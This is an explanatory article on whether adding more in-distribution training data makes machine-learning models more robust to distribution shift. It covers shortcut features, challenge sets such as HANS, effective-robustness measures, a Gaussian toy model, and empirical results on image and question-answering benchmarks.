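# Does more in-distribution training data make models more robust to distribution shift?

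## What does it mean to add in-distribution data, and how is robustness measured?

A machine-learning model is robust to distribution shift if it still works well when the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on. The difference is often mundane, as when engineers train a satellite-image classifier on one decade's photographs and run it on the next decade's, or a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's scans. Accuracy usually drops, and an obvious remedy is to collect more of the same kind of training data. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because they mean different things by "more data" and by "robust".

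In supervised learning, training adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs match the correct labels for a set of example inputs. Statisticians treat these examples as random draws from a training distribution over inputs and labels. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call this distribution D. They measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of draws from D that were not used in training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on draws from a second distribution, D′, for the same task. Older theory bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between D and D′, but unless the distributions are close, the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy.

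### Core and spurious features

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) discusses the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which follows. A model can reach that answer by working out who paid whom, or by checking only that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, but all its words still appear in the premise, so the word-matching model gets the answer wrong.

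A core feature, such as who paid whom, has the same relation to the label in training and at test time. A spurious feature, or shortcut, such as word overlap, predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes at test time. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) formalizes this distinction by splitting each input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*. Given *c*, the label is independent of *s*. But *c* and *s* are correlated in the training data, so *s* alone still predicts the label. If the test distribution draws *c* and *s* independently, a model loses accuracy to the extent that its output depends on *s*.

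Training data usually contain some counterexamples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. McCoy and colleagues counted them in MNLI, a crowdsourced NLI collection of about 393,000 training pairs. Predicting entailment from word overlap gave the right label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so this shortcut is right about 89% of the time where it applies. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the rate of counterexamples in a whole training set as the probability that the label the spurious feature suggests differs from the true one. A model may learn less from 133 of the 261 counterexamples, because the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and the model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

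McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS to test whether models do take the shortcut. It contains 30,000 template-generated pairs, half of which agree with word-overlap shortcuts and half of which break them. In 2019 they trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then among the strongest language models. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On the half of HANS that breaks the shortcuts, guessing would score 50%, but most scores fell below 10%, and BERT scored zero on pairs that simply swap subject and object.

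### Four things called "more data"

Adding in-distribution data most literally means collecting **more examples from the same distribution**. For an NLI dataset, that means hiring the same kind of crowdworkers, giving them the same instructions, and having them write more pairs. If MNLI doubled in this way, one would expect about 4,316 supporting cases and 522 counterexamples, in the same proportion as before. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, call this single-source scaling, and it is the sense that matters here. Researchers mostly study its effect by removing examples from an existing dataset. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cut ImageNet's standard training set of about 1.3 million labelled images by factors from 2 to 32. Miller and colleagues trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10,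 a smaller image collection, ranging from 1% to 80% of it.

A model can also make **more passes over the same examples**, called epochs. Extra epochs can affect OOD accuracy differently from extra examples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI for longer than usual. ID accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but OOD accuracy, measured on HANS, kept rising until about the tenth with no new examples.

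Recent work on language models makes it still more important to distinguish adding new examples from repeating old ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions with long written reasoning, holding the total number of parameter updates at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three mathematics and science benchmarks after one pass over 51,200 solutions, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Fresh examples lowered the loss (the error that training minimises), while extra passes did not reliably improve performance on the task and eroded the model's ability to follow general instructions.

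The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments held different things constant. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so more examples meant fewer passes over the data. The other experiment fixed the number of passes, so more examples also meant more updates. The scores differ too. Kopiczko and colleagues saw loss on held-out examples rise while benchmark accuracy improved, and much of the improvement seems to have come from models learning to end their answers. Models trained for a single pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes. A curve of accuracy against number of examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters held constant.

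**Data from new sources** change the distribution itself. Hospitals often face this problem because a single site has few patients, so they pool records with other sites. Shen and colleagues studied intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals and found that adding data from another hospital could raise or lower accuracy at the hospital of interest. The larger dataset helps, but the mismatch between hospitals hurts. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a second hospital's medical images could hurt performance even when it made the training data more like the test data. Each hospital's images carried recognisable artefacts, which became correlated with disease once the two hospitals' data were mixed, giving the model a shortcut. Neither study is evidence that adding more data from the same source hurts.

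The last option is **more pretraining data**, the huge general collection that modern models learn from before they are fine-tuned on labelled examples of a task. Tu and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from ten times as much text. After fine-tuning on the same MNLI pairs, the base-sized BERT scored 62.5% on HANS and the base-sized RoBERTa scored 74.1%. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, increased RoBERTa's pretraining text from 10 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) and found that average robustness improved in NLI and in judging the sentiment of reviews, but not in question answering. Pretraining can also go on too long. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that after fine-tuning, a small model pretrained on 3 trillion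 tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion.

Pretraining makes the term "out-of-distribution" less clear. Miller and colleagues sensibly use "ID" for the distribution of the task's own training set, whatever the model learned from earlier, so a nominally OOD test may contain the kinds of material the model saw in pretraining. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined CLIP, an image model known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as photographs. A web collection used to train such models held at least 16 million sketches, paintings and similar renditions. When the researchers trained CLIP on natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

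### Kinds of shifted test

OOD tests come from several traditions.

- A natural shift is a difference between real datasets that nobody designed to defeat a model; Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, give the example of one question-answering test based on Wikipedia articles and another based on Amazon product reviews.
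- A challenge set, such as HANS, targets a known shortcut with examples on which the shortcut gives wrong answers.
- A contrast set, a term from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, consists of test examples that people have edited slightly, usually so that the correct label changes.
- An adversarially constructed benchmark collects examples that some model got wrong, as in the NLI dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gathered by asking people to fool one.

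The swapped pair about the judge and the actor could belong to more than one of these types of test set. It belongs in a challenge set if someone generated it from a template to catch models that rely on word-matching, and in a contrast set if an annotator made it by editing an existing test item.

Tiny perturbations of pixels or tokens, which the literature confusingly calls "adversarial examples", are a different problem. The attacker looks for a change that flips the model's answer without changing the correct label. Gardner and colleagues describe this as almost the methodological opposite of a contrast set. One kind of robustness also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between models' resistance to pixel attacks and their robustness on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set.

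### Three measures of robustness

The simplest measure is raw OOD accuracy, the share of correct answers on the shifted test. Another is the ID-OOD gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists both among the usual metrics. The two can rank models differently. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy but also the larger gap, at 14 points compared with 5.

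Taori and colleagues wanted to credit the first model for this without relying on the gap alone, since the size of the gap tends to vary with ID accuracy even among quite ordinary models. Their solution, effective robustness, compares a model with what one would expect of a model that has the same ID accuracy. They took 78 ImageNet models trained in the standard way, plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

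effective robustness = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID)

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The line is straight only on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy x by ln(x / (1 − x)). This stretches the region near 100%, where further gains are hard to win: going from 90% to 95% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 68%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the prediction out in full:

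β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and expit, the inverse of the logit, converts the result back into an accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, which means its accuracy under shift is typical for a model with its ID accuracy. Such a model can still lose a lot of accuracy under shift.

To compare the three measures, suppose the fitted line maps 80% ID accuracy to 60% OOD accuracy and 90% to 75%, so w is about 0.85 and b is about −0.78. Suppose also that someone trains a model on 1,000 examples, then retrains it from scratch on 100,000 examples from the same distribution.

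| Training examples | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy the line predicts | ID-OOD gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 66% | 60% | 14 points | 6 points |
| 100,000 | 90% | 75% | 75% | 15 points | 0 points |

Raw OOD accuracy rises by 9 points, so the second model is the better choice for use on the shifted data. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy grows slightly, from 14 points to 15. Effective robustness falls from 6 points to 0, because the small-data model did better on the shifted data than its ID accuracy would predict, while the large-data model does only as well as predicted. Someone could therefore conclude from this table that more data helped, made little difference, or did harm, depending on the measure they used.

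Effective robustness needs the most care of the three because it can rise while a model's accuracy falls both in and out of distribution. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much an intervention changes OOD accuracy. In one of their tests, on neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet among models with the ResNet-50 architecture, the same kind of training lowered OOD accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

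The line also depends on the choice of ID test. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test came from YFCC. They propose predicting OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together. This problem affects comparisons between models with different pretraining, but comparisons between smaller and larger samples of one dataset largely avoid it because every model shares the same training distribution.

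None of the three measures can make up for a badly chosen test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used OOD test sets and found groups of examples on which higher ID accuracy went with *lower* OOD accuracy, even though the averages looked good. Some of these groups made up more than half of the full test set. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the related criticism that many popular OOD benchmarks never shift the spurious correlation in a way that would hurt a model relying on it. For example, a model that only matches words will score well on the product reviews if word overlap goes with entailment there as it did in the training data.

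## Why does the spurious-correlation account predict that more data will not help?

Much of the doubt about collecting more in-distribution data comes from one argument about shortcuts. It has four steps.

1. Training reduces a model's errors on the training examples, so it rewards any feature that predicts the label there, core or spurious.
2. A larger sample from the same distribution contains the same correlations in about the same proportions.
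3. As the sample grows, the model approaches the most accurate rule for the training distribution, and that rule includes the shortcut if the shortcut adds to its accuracy.
4. When the relation between shortcut and label changes, the rule makes mistakes that further examples from the training distribution could not have prevented.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first step with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier does well by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it fails on cows photographed on a beach. More photographs from the same source would mostly show cows on grass again. Splitting a large collection at random and looking for correlations that differ between the halves would not help either, because both halves follow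 the same distribution. One would have to know, for example, that the photographs came from two countries, and that cows stood on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) states the second step almost word for word, arguing that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. Rules based on shape, on position, and on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures, and all three would fit a million more pictures of the same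 kind just as well.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, separate what a larger sample fixes from what it may leave alone. They consider shifts that change only how often a spurious attribute accompanies each label, and prove that

|training loss − OOD loss| ≤ |training loss − ID loss| + CSV

CSV (conditional spurious variation) measures how much the model's average loss within a class depends on the spurious attribute. For a classifier of hair colour, CSV would include the difference between the loss on blond men and the loss on blond women. The first term on the right normally shrinks as the sample grows, but CSV depends on which rule the model has learned, so a larger sample does not necessarily reduce it.

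Yi and colleagues also prove that the best possible rule for a training distribution can be nearly perfect on that distribution and still fail under such a shift. This rule minimises the loss over the whole distribution, and a learner would approach it with unlimited data, so the result directly supports the third and fourth steps. But they prove only that such cases exist, which shows that the account can be right about some tasks without showing how many.

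### A weak and a strong prediction

People draw two predictions from this argument. The weak prediction is that, as the training set grows, OOD accuracy levels off below what a model using only core features would reach. The strong prediction is that OOD accuracy falls.

A learning curve that rises and then flattens counts against the strong prediction but fits the weak one. Some curves do fall. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports that on several datasets with natural shifts, more training data improved the ID performance of some neural networks but worsened their OOD performance.

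The four steps support the weak prediction more directly than the strong one. A model trained on few examples learns both the core and the spurious features poorly, and more data helps it learn both better. Whether OOD accuracy rises or falls depends on which improvement has the larger effect after the shift, and predicting that requires a quantitative model.

### A Gaussian model of both predictions

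*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a simple model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the core features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the spurious features follow another with mean yμ_s and standard deviation σ_s. Only the relation between the label and the spurious features may change at test time.

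Two numbers summarise how much evidence each group of features carries about the label:

a = ‖μ_c‖² / σ_c²  b = ‖μ_s‖² / σ_s²

These are squared ratios of mean to noise. A classifier that knew the true means and used only the core features would have an accuracy of Φ(√a), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. With both groups of features, it would reach Φ(√(a+b)) on the training distribution, so ignoring the shortcut lowers ID accuracy.

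Joshi and He work out which weights least-squares regression assigns to the features after unlimited data. The result is easiest to read if one first divides every feature by its noise level, a step called whitening. Writing μ for the whitened means of all the features together, the inputs then have covariance I + μμᵀ, and the solution is

w = (I + μμᵀ)⁻¹ μ = μ / (1 + a + b)

Each feature thus receives a weight proportional to its mean, whether it is core or spurious. This is because the two groups play the same role in generating the training data, and only the test distribution distinguishes them.

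Joshi and He assume infinite samples for this calculation, as do Rosenfeld and colleagues, who wanted to leave finite-sample effects out of their analysis. Those effects are what matter here, so the illustration below extends the model to a sample of n examples with d features. The learner is about the simplest one possible. It multiplies each whitened training example by its label and averages the results:

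ŵ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / n = μ + g/√n

Here g is a vector of d independent standard normal errors. As n grows, ŵ approaches μ, which points in the same direction as the least-squares solution and so gives the same classifications.

To classify a new example x, the learner takes the sign of ŵ·x. It is right when y(ŵ·x) is positive. For an example from the training distribution, this quantity is normal with mean ŵ·μ and standard deviation ‖ŵ‖. The mean is close to a + b. The squared length ‖ŵ‖² is close to a + b + d/n, because each of the d errors adds about 1/n. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

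ID accuracy ≈ Φ( (a + b) / √(a + b + d/n) )

If the spurious relation reverses at test time, so that the spurious mean changes sign, the spurious features subtract from the score instead of adding to it. The length of ŵ does not change:

reversed accuracy ≈ Φ( (a − b) / √(a + b + d/n) )

If the spurious features merely stop predicting the label, their mean becomes zero, leaving only *a* in the numerator. All three formulas are approximate because they replace random quantities with their averages, but they are accurate enough for the examples below, which have 100 features.

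| Core evidence a | Spurious evidence b | Examples n | ID accuracy | Accuracy if the spurious relation disappears | Accuracy if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 | 92% | 64% | 24% |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 96% | 67% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | unlimited | 98% | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 96% | 91% | 81% |
| 3 | 1 | unlimited | 98% | 93% | 84% |

More data lowers reversed accuracy from 24% to 16% when the spurious evidence is stronger, but the same increase raises it from 76% to 84% when the core evidence is stronger. ID accuracy is identical in the two cases, so no one could tell from the ordinary test set alone whether the extra data was helping or hurting under shift.

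The sample size enters the formulas only through d/n, the noise in the learned weights. More data reduces that noise but doesn't change the ratio of core to spurious weight. With less noise, the model follows the remaining signal more consistently, so its accuracy on the shifted data rises if that signal favors the correct label and falls if it favors the wrong one.

The strong prediction therefore applies in far fewer cases than it first appears to. Suppose the shift multiplies the spurious mean by k, where 1 means no change, 0 means the relation has disappeared and −1 means it has fully reversed. The numerator becomes a + kb, and more data helps whenever that is positive. With a = 1 and b = 3, more data hurts only if k is below −1/3. In this model, more data hurts only when the relation reverses by enough to outweigh the core evidence, so a shortcut that weakens or vanishes never makes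 extra data harmful, however strong the shortcut was in training.

It also follows that accuracy on a single shifted population can fall with more data only if it is already below 50%. On a test set that mixes populations, accuracy can fall from above 50%. For example, if half the test examples came from the training distribution and half from the reversed one, with a = 1 and b = 3, overall accuracy would fall from 58% to 57%. Still, if a reversed shortcut explains a falling curve, the model should do worse than chance on some identifiable group of test examples.

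The weak prediction is better supported. With unlimited data, a classifier using only the core features would score 84% when a = 1 and 96% when a = 3, however the spurious features changed. The learner in the table stays below those figures under both kinds of shift. The missing information is how the spurious features will behave at test time. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a similar Gaussian model and finds that the best linear rule for the reversed group differs from the original rule only in the sign of the spurious weight, and is as accurate on that group as the original is on ordinary examples.

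The learner in this toy model is cruder than any neural network, but a similar division between noise and reliance appears in robotics. *PerturBot* (2026) fine-tuned a robot-control model on 125 to 1,000 demonstrations, holding the number of training steps fixed. The increase in data raised task success by 18 points, but a score for how far the model relied on task-relevant evidence changed by only 0.04. With a training method that perturbs the demonstrations, the same increase raised success by 48 points and the reliance score by 0.30. Adding ordinary demonstrations therefore left the shortcut mostly intact, as the account predicts, but still improved task success.

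### When the best rule leaves the shortcut out

The third step of the argument holds only if the shortcut adds information beyond the core features, since otherwise the best rule for the training distribution would not use it. In the Gaussian model the shortcut always does, because the core features are noisy and the spurious features have separate noise. The spurious features therefore help predict the label when the core features are ambiguous.

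Arjovsky and colleagues built an image task with the same property, Colored MNIST. The model must classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. The digits are red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% at test time. In an equal mix of the two training sets, colour predicts the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so the most accurate rule follows colour even when the two disagree. That rule scores 85% in distribution and 10% on the test data, whereas a rule based on shape would score 75% on both. Adding any number of training images from the same mix would not change which rule is most accurate in distribution.

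This example depends largely on the wrong labels. Without them, shape would always predict the label correctly, and colour would add no information. A model that still used colour would make avoidable errors on the training distribution, so training would tend to reduce its reliance on colour.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses a case of this more favourable kind, in which the labels are noisy but the spurious features add no predictive information beyond the core ones. The paper proves that ordinary linear regression then learns no spurious correlation on average, provided there are enough examples for a unique solution. The estimated weights equal the true ones, which are zero for every spurious feature, plus an error from the label noise that averages to zero.

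The result changes when one adds a penalty on large weights, as people often do to reduce overfitting. The penalty discourages the model from putting all its weight on the core features, so some of the weight moves to spurious features that correlate with them. The same paper proves that tuning the penalty to minimize ID loss does not prevent this. The penalty with the lowest ID loss lies in a range where the model learns a spurious correlation, and where a larger penalty would make the model rely on it more. The best rule for the distribution would not contain this shortcut, so it comes from how the model is trained.

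Whether more data helps therefore depends a good deal on whether a real task resembles Colored MNIST or this regression. A perfect reader of the earlier sentences about the judge and the actor would gain nothing from counting shared words, which puts NLI closer to the regression, at least where annotators agree on the labels. However, a model that reads imperfectly has only a noisy version of the core feature, so word overlap gives it useful evidence. A shortcut in the same dataset can therefore improve a weak model's predictions without improving a strong model's. The counterexamples in a larger sample may help here, since they are the cases in which relying on the shortcut makes the model less accurate.

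Neural networks also err in the other direction, by relying on a shortcut more than the best rule would. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with two features, a core feature and a shortcut, and compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier, which makes some use of the shortcut when the two are correlated. Linear models stayed fairly close to the optimum. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied too heavily on the more available feature, and the excess grew with depth. The networks favoured the shortcut even in a setting where it was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, because the shortcut's signal was 64 times larger. An image classifier, ResNet-18,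 behaved similarly when the shortcut was an object that took up more of the picture.

These findings make the account's third step look optimistic, because a network may rely on a shortcut that the best rule would use only slightly. But the synthetic experiments always used 3,200 training examples, so they do not show whether this excess reliance would shrink, persist or grow with more data.

### Do larger datasets contain more artifacts?

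*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) makes a separate, statistical argument. It starts from the claim that no single word should reveal the answer to a language-understanding task. The word "amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. The paper calls a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature, and it counts any statistically significant departure from this as a dataset artifact.

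They model biased data collection as a process of rejection. Imagine that someone draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels, positive and negative. Whenever a negative example contains a certain word, this person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with that word that remain, the share with a positive label is

1 / (2 − r)

With no bias, the share is 50%. It rises to about 53% when r is 0.1 and to 67% when r is 0.5. The formula does not include the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way brings the observed share closer to the biased value without moving that value toward 50%.

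What does change is how easily one can detect the bias. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test statistic,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among the examples containing the word, p₀ is the share one would expect without bias, and n is now the number of times the word occurs. They apply it to SNLI, a crowdsourced NLI dataset with three labels, so p₀ is one third. Suppose a word goes with entailment 36% of the time instead of 33.3%. After 300 occurrences z is about 1, which could easily be chance. After 30,000 occurrences it is 9.8, which could not. For a fixed bias, z grows with the square root of n.

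Gardner and colleagues test about 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, a z of roughly 5. The word in this example would cross it at a little under 8,000 occurrences. A very large number of words cross the threshold in the full SNLI dataset and far fewer do in a random 24% of it, so in this sense larger datasets do have more artifacts.

The word's association with entailment is 2.7 percentage points at both sample sizes. The larger sample only makes the estimate more certain, so larger datasets are not more misleading. Small samples also contain more accidental correlations, which the test is designed to ignore. At 300 occurrences, about a third of unbiased words will deviate by 2.7 points or more by chance, and a model cannot distinguish these accidents from real regularities. At 30,000 occurrences, the typical accidental deviation is about a quarter of a point. The larger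 dataset therefore has more statistically detectable artifacts but fewer accidental correlations for a model to learn, just as d/n shrinks in the Gaussian model while a and b stay fixed.

### A detectable correlation need not be one the model uses

Gardner and colleagues checked whether models respond to these words. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave them to a trained model as single-word inputs. For a model trained on SNLI, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-z words did. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points.

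Gardner and colleagues think the difference arises because RTE has about a hundredth as much data. That explanation would directly support the idea that more data strengthens shortcuts, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two models had different architectures, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and the two datasets differ in much besides size. Training one architecture on nested subsets of SNLI would be a better test. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a one-word input is very unnatural, and that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

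A more basic objection to counting correlations is that a word must correlate with the label to be a shortcut, but that is far from sufficient. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore at much greater risk when the reviewers change than one that relies on "amazing", yet the z-test flags both words. Eisenstein also shows that in a simple grammar of reviews, words of praise would be uninformative on their own only if negation were balanced exactly, which almost never happens in real language, so deciding which correlations are dangerous takes knowledge of the task.

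*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) fairly criticizes researchers for defining "spurious correlation" inconsistently, and warns that balancing a dataset until no such correlation remains would discard meaningful signal. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why that signal can matter. A model should ignore the director's name in a film review, because changing it does not change whether the review is positive. But removing "not" from a sentence often changes what follows from it, so a model has to use the word, and goes wrong only when it ignores the context. Joshi and colleagues put word overlap in the same category as "not", since replacing a shared word in the hypothesis usually destroys the entailment.

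This affects how much one should infer from HANS, whose results are a large part of why the account is persuasive. Joshi and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, one from HANS and one from MNLI's own held-out data. BERT was right on 13% of the HANS pairs and 83% of the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large was right on 56% and 94%. A model that equated overlap with entailment would have failed on both sets.

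Joshi and colleagues suggest that HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". BERT showed some reliance on overlap in the MNLI data, scoring 14 points higher on pairs with entailment than on pairs without, but the gap on HANS was 86 points. If part of that larger gap reflects grammar that was rare in training, the second step of the argument supports using more data. A larger sample would contain the same small proportion of passive sentences but a greater number of them, giving the model more examples to learn from.

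## Does more data usually raise accuracy on natural shifts?

More in-distribution data raises accuracy on most of the natural shifts that researchers have measured. The main evidence is from 2020 and 2021 and covers the image classifiers and question-answering systems of that time. Newer learning curves for heart recordings, forecasts and language models mostly rise too, but the gains are often much smaller under shift than in distribution.

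### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, so a model's ID accuracy was enough to predict its OOD accuracy.

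The line is straight on a probit scale. This scale replaces each accuracy with the number t for which Φ(t) equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Like the logit scale, the probit scale stretches the region near 100%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | What changes at test time | Models | R² |
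|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | A re-collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source, CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A re-collected test set, ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
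| iWildCam (animal photographs), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

In the most relevant experiment, Miller and colleagues varied only the size of the training set. They trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of it, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both tests, but the models still fell on the same line as those trained on the full data, with an R² of 0.99. The same happened with CINIC-10, the artificial fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images. More data raised OOD accuracy on all five shifts, while effective robustness, the height above the line, stayed near zero.

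The satellite result is probably the most useful of these in practice, because users would face the same kind of shift. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. CIFAR-10.2 copies the procedure used to build CIFAR-10, so a shortcut that worked on the original probably still works there. None of the five tests was designed to break a shortcut.

The line also has exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model must detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On a shift like this, if more data improves ID accuracy, one can't infer that it has improved OOD accuracy too.

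### Earlier results on ImageNet and question answering

Taori and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about ImageNet in 2020. When they cut the training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. They also examined 30 models trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, mostly from other sources. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. But of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, more than 200 times as many as ImageNet contains, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.23 points below it. Taori and colleagues credit the improvements to more diverse data, though these models also differ in architecture and training method.

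In the corresponding study for language, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD. SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. They gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions as the original project and varied only the source of the passages, using Wikipedia for one set and *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon product reviews for the others. They ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on each set and scored them by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

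| Source of passages | Average drop in model F1 | Drop in human F1 | F1 gained per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The researchers produced the human scores themselves. Each practised on 500 training questions, and together they answered about 1,000 questions per test set. Their scores hardly fell, so harder questions can't explain most of the models' losses. On the new Wikipedia set, the models' scores differed from their original scores by only 1.5 points on average, so small differences in how the crowdworkers did the job can't explain the losses either.

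Models that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on every new test, but the gap between their SQuAD and new-test scores shrank slowly. Ten more points on SQuAD would cut the 17.4-point gap on Amazon reviews by only about 3.6 points.

This study compared existing models and did not vary the amount of training data, so it supports collecting more data only indirectly. That support depends on the assumption that a model improved by extra data would follow the same line as one improved by a better architecture, which the CIFAR-10 experiments make reasonable. A more serious limitation is that the same procedure produced both the training questions and all the test questions. If crowdworkers tend to reuse the passage's wording in their questions, for instance, a model could exploit that habit just as well on Reddit posts.

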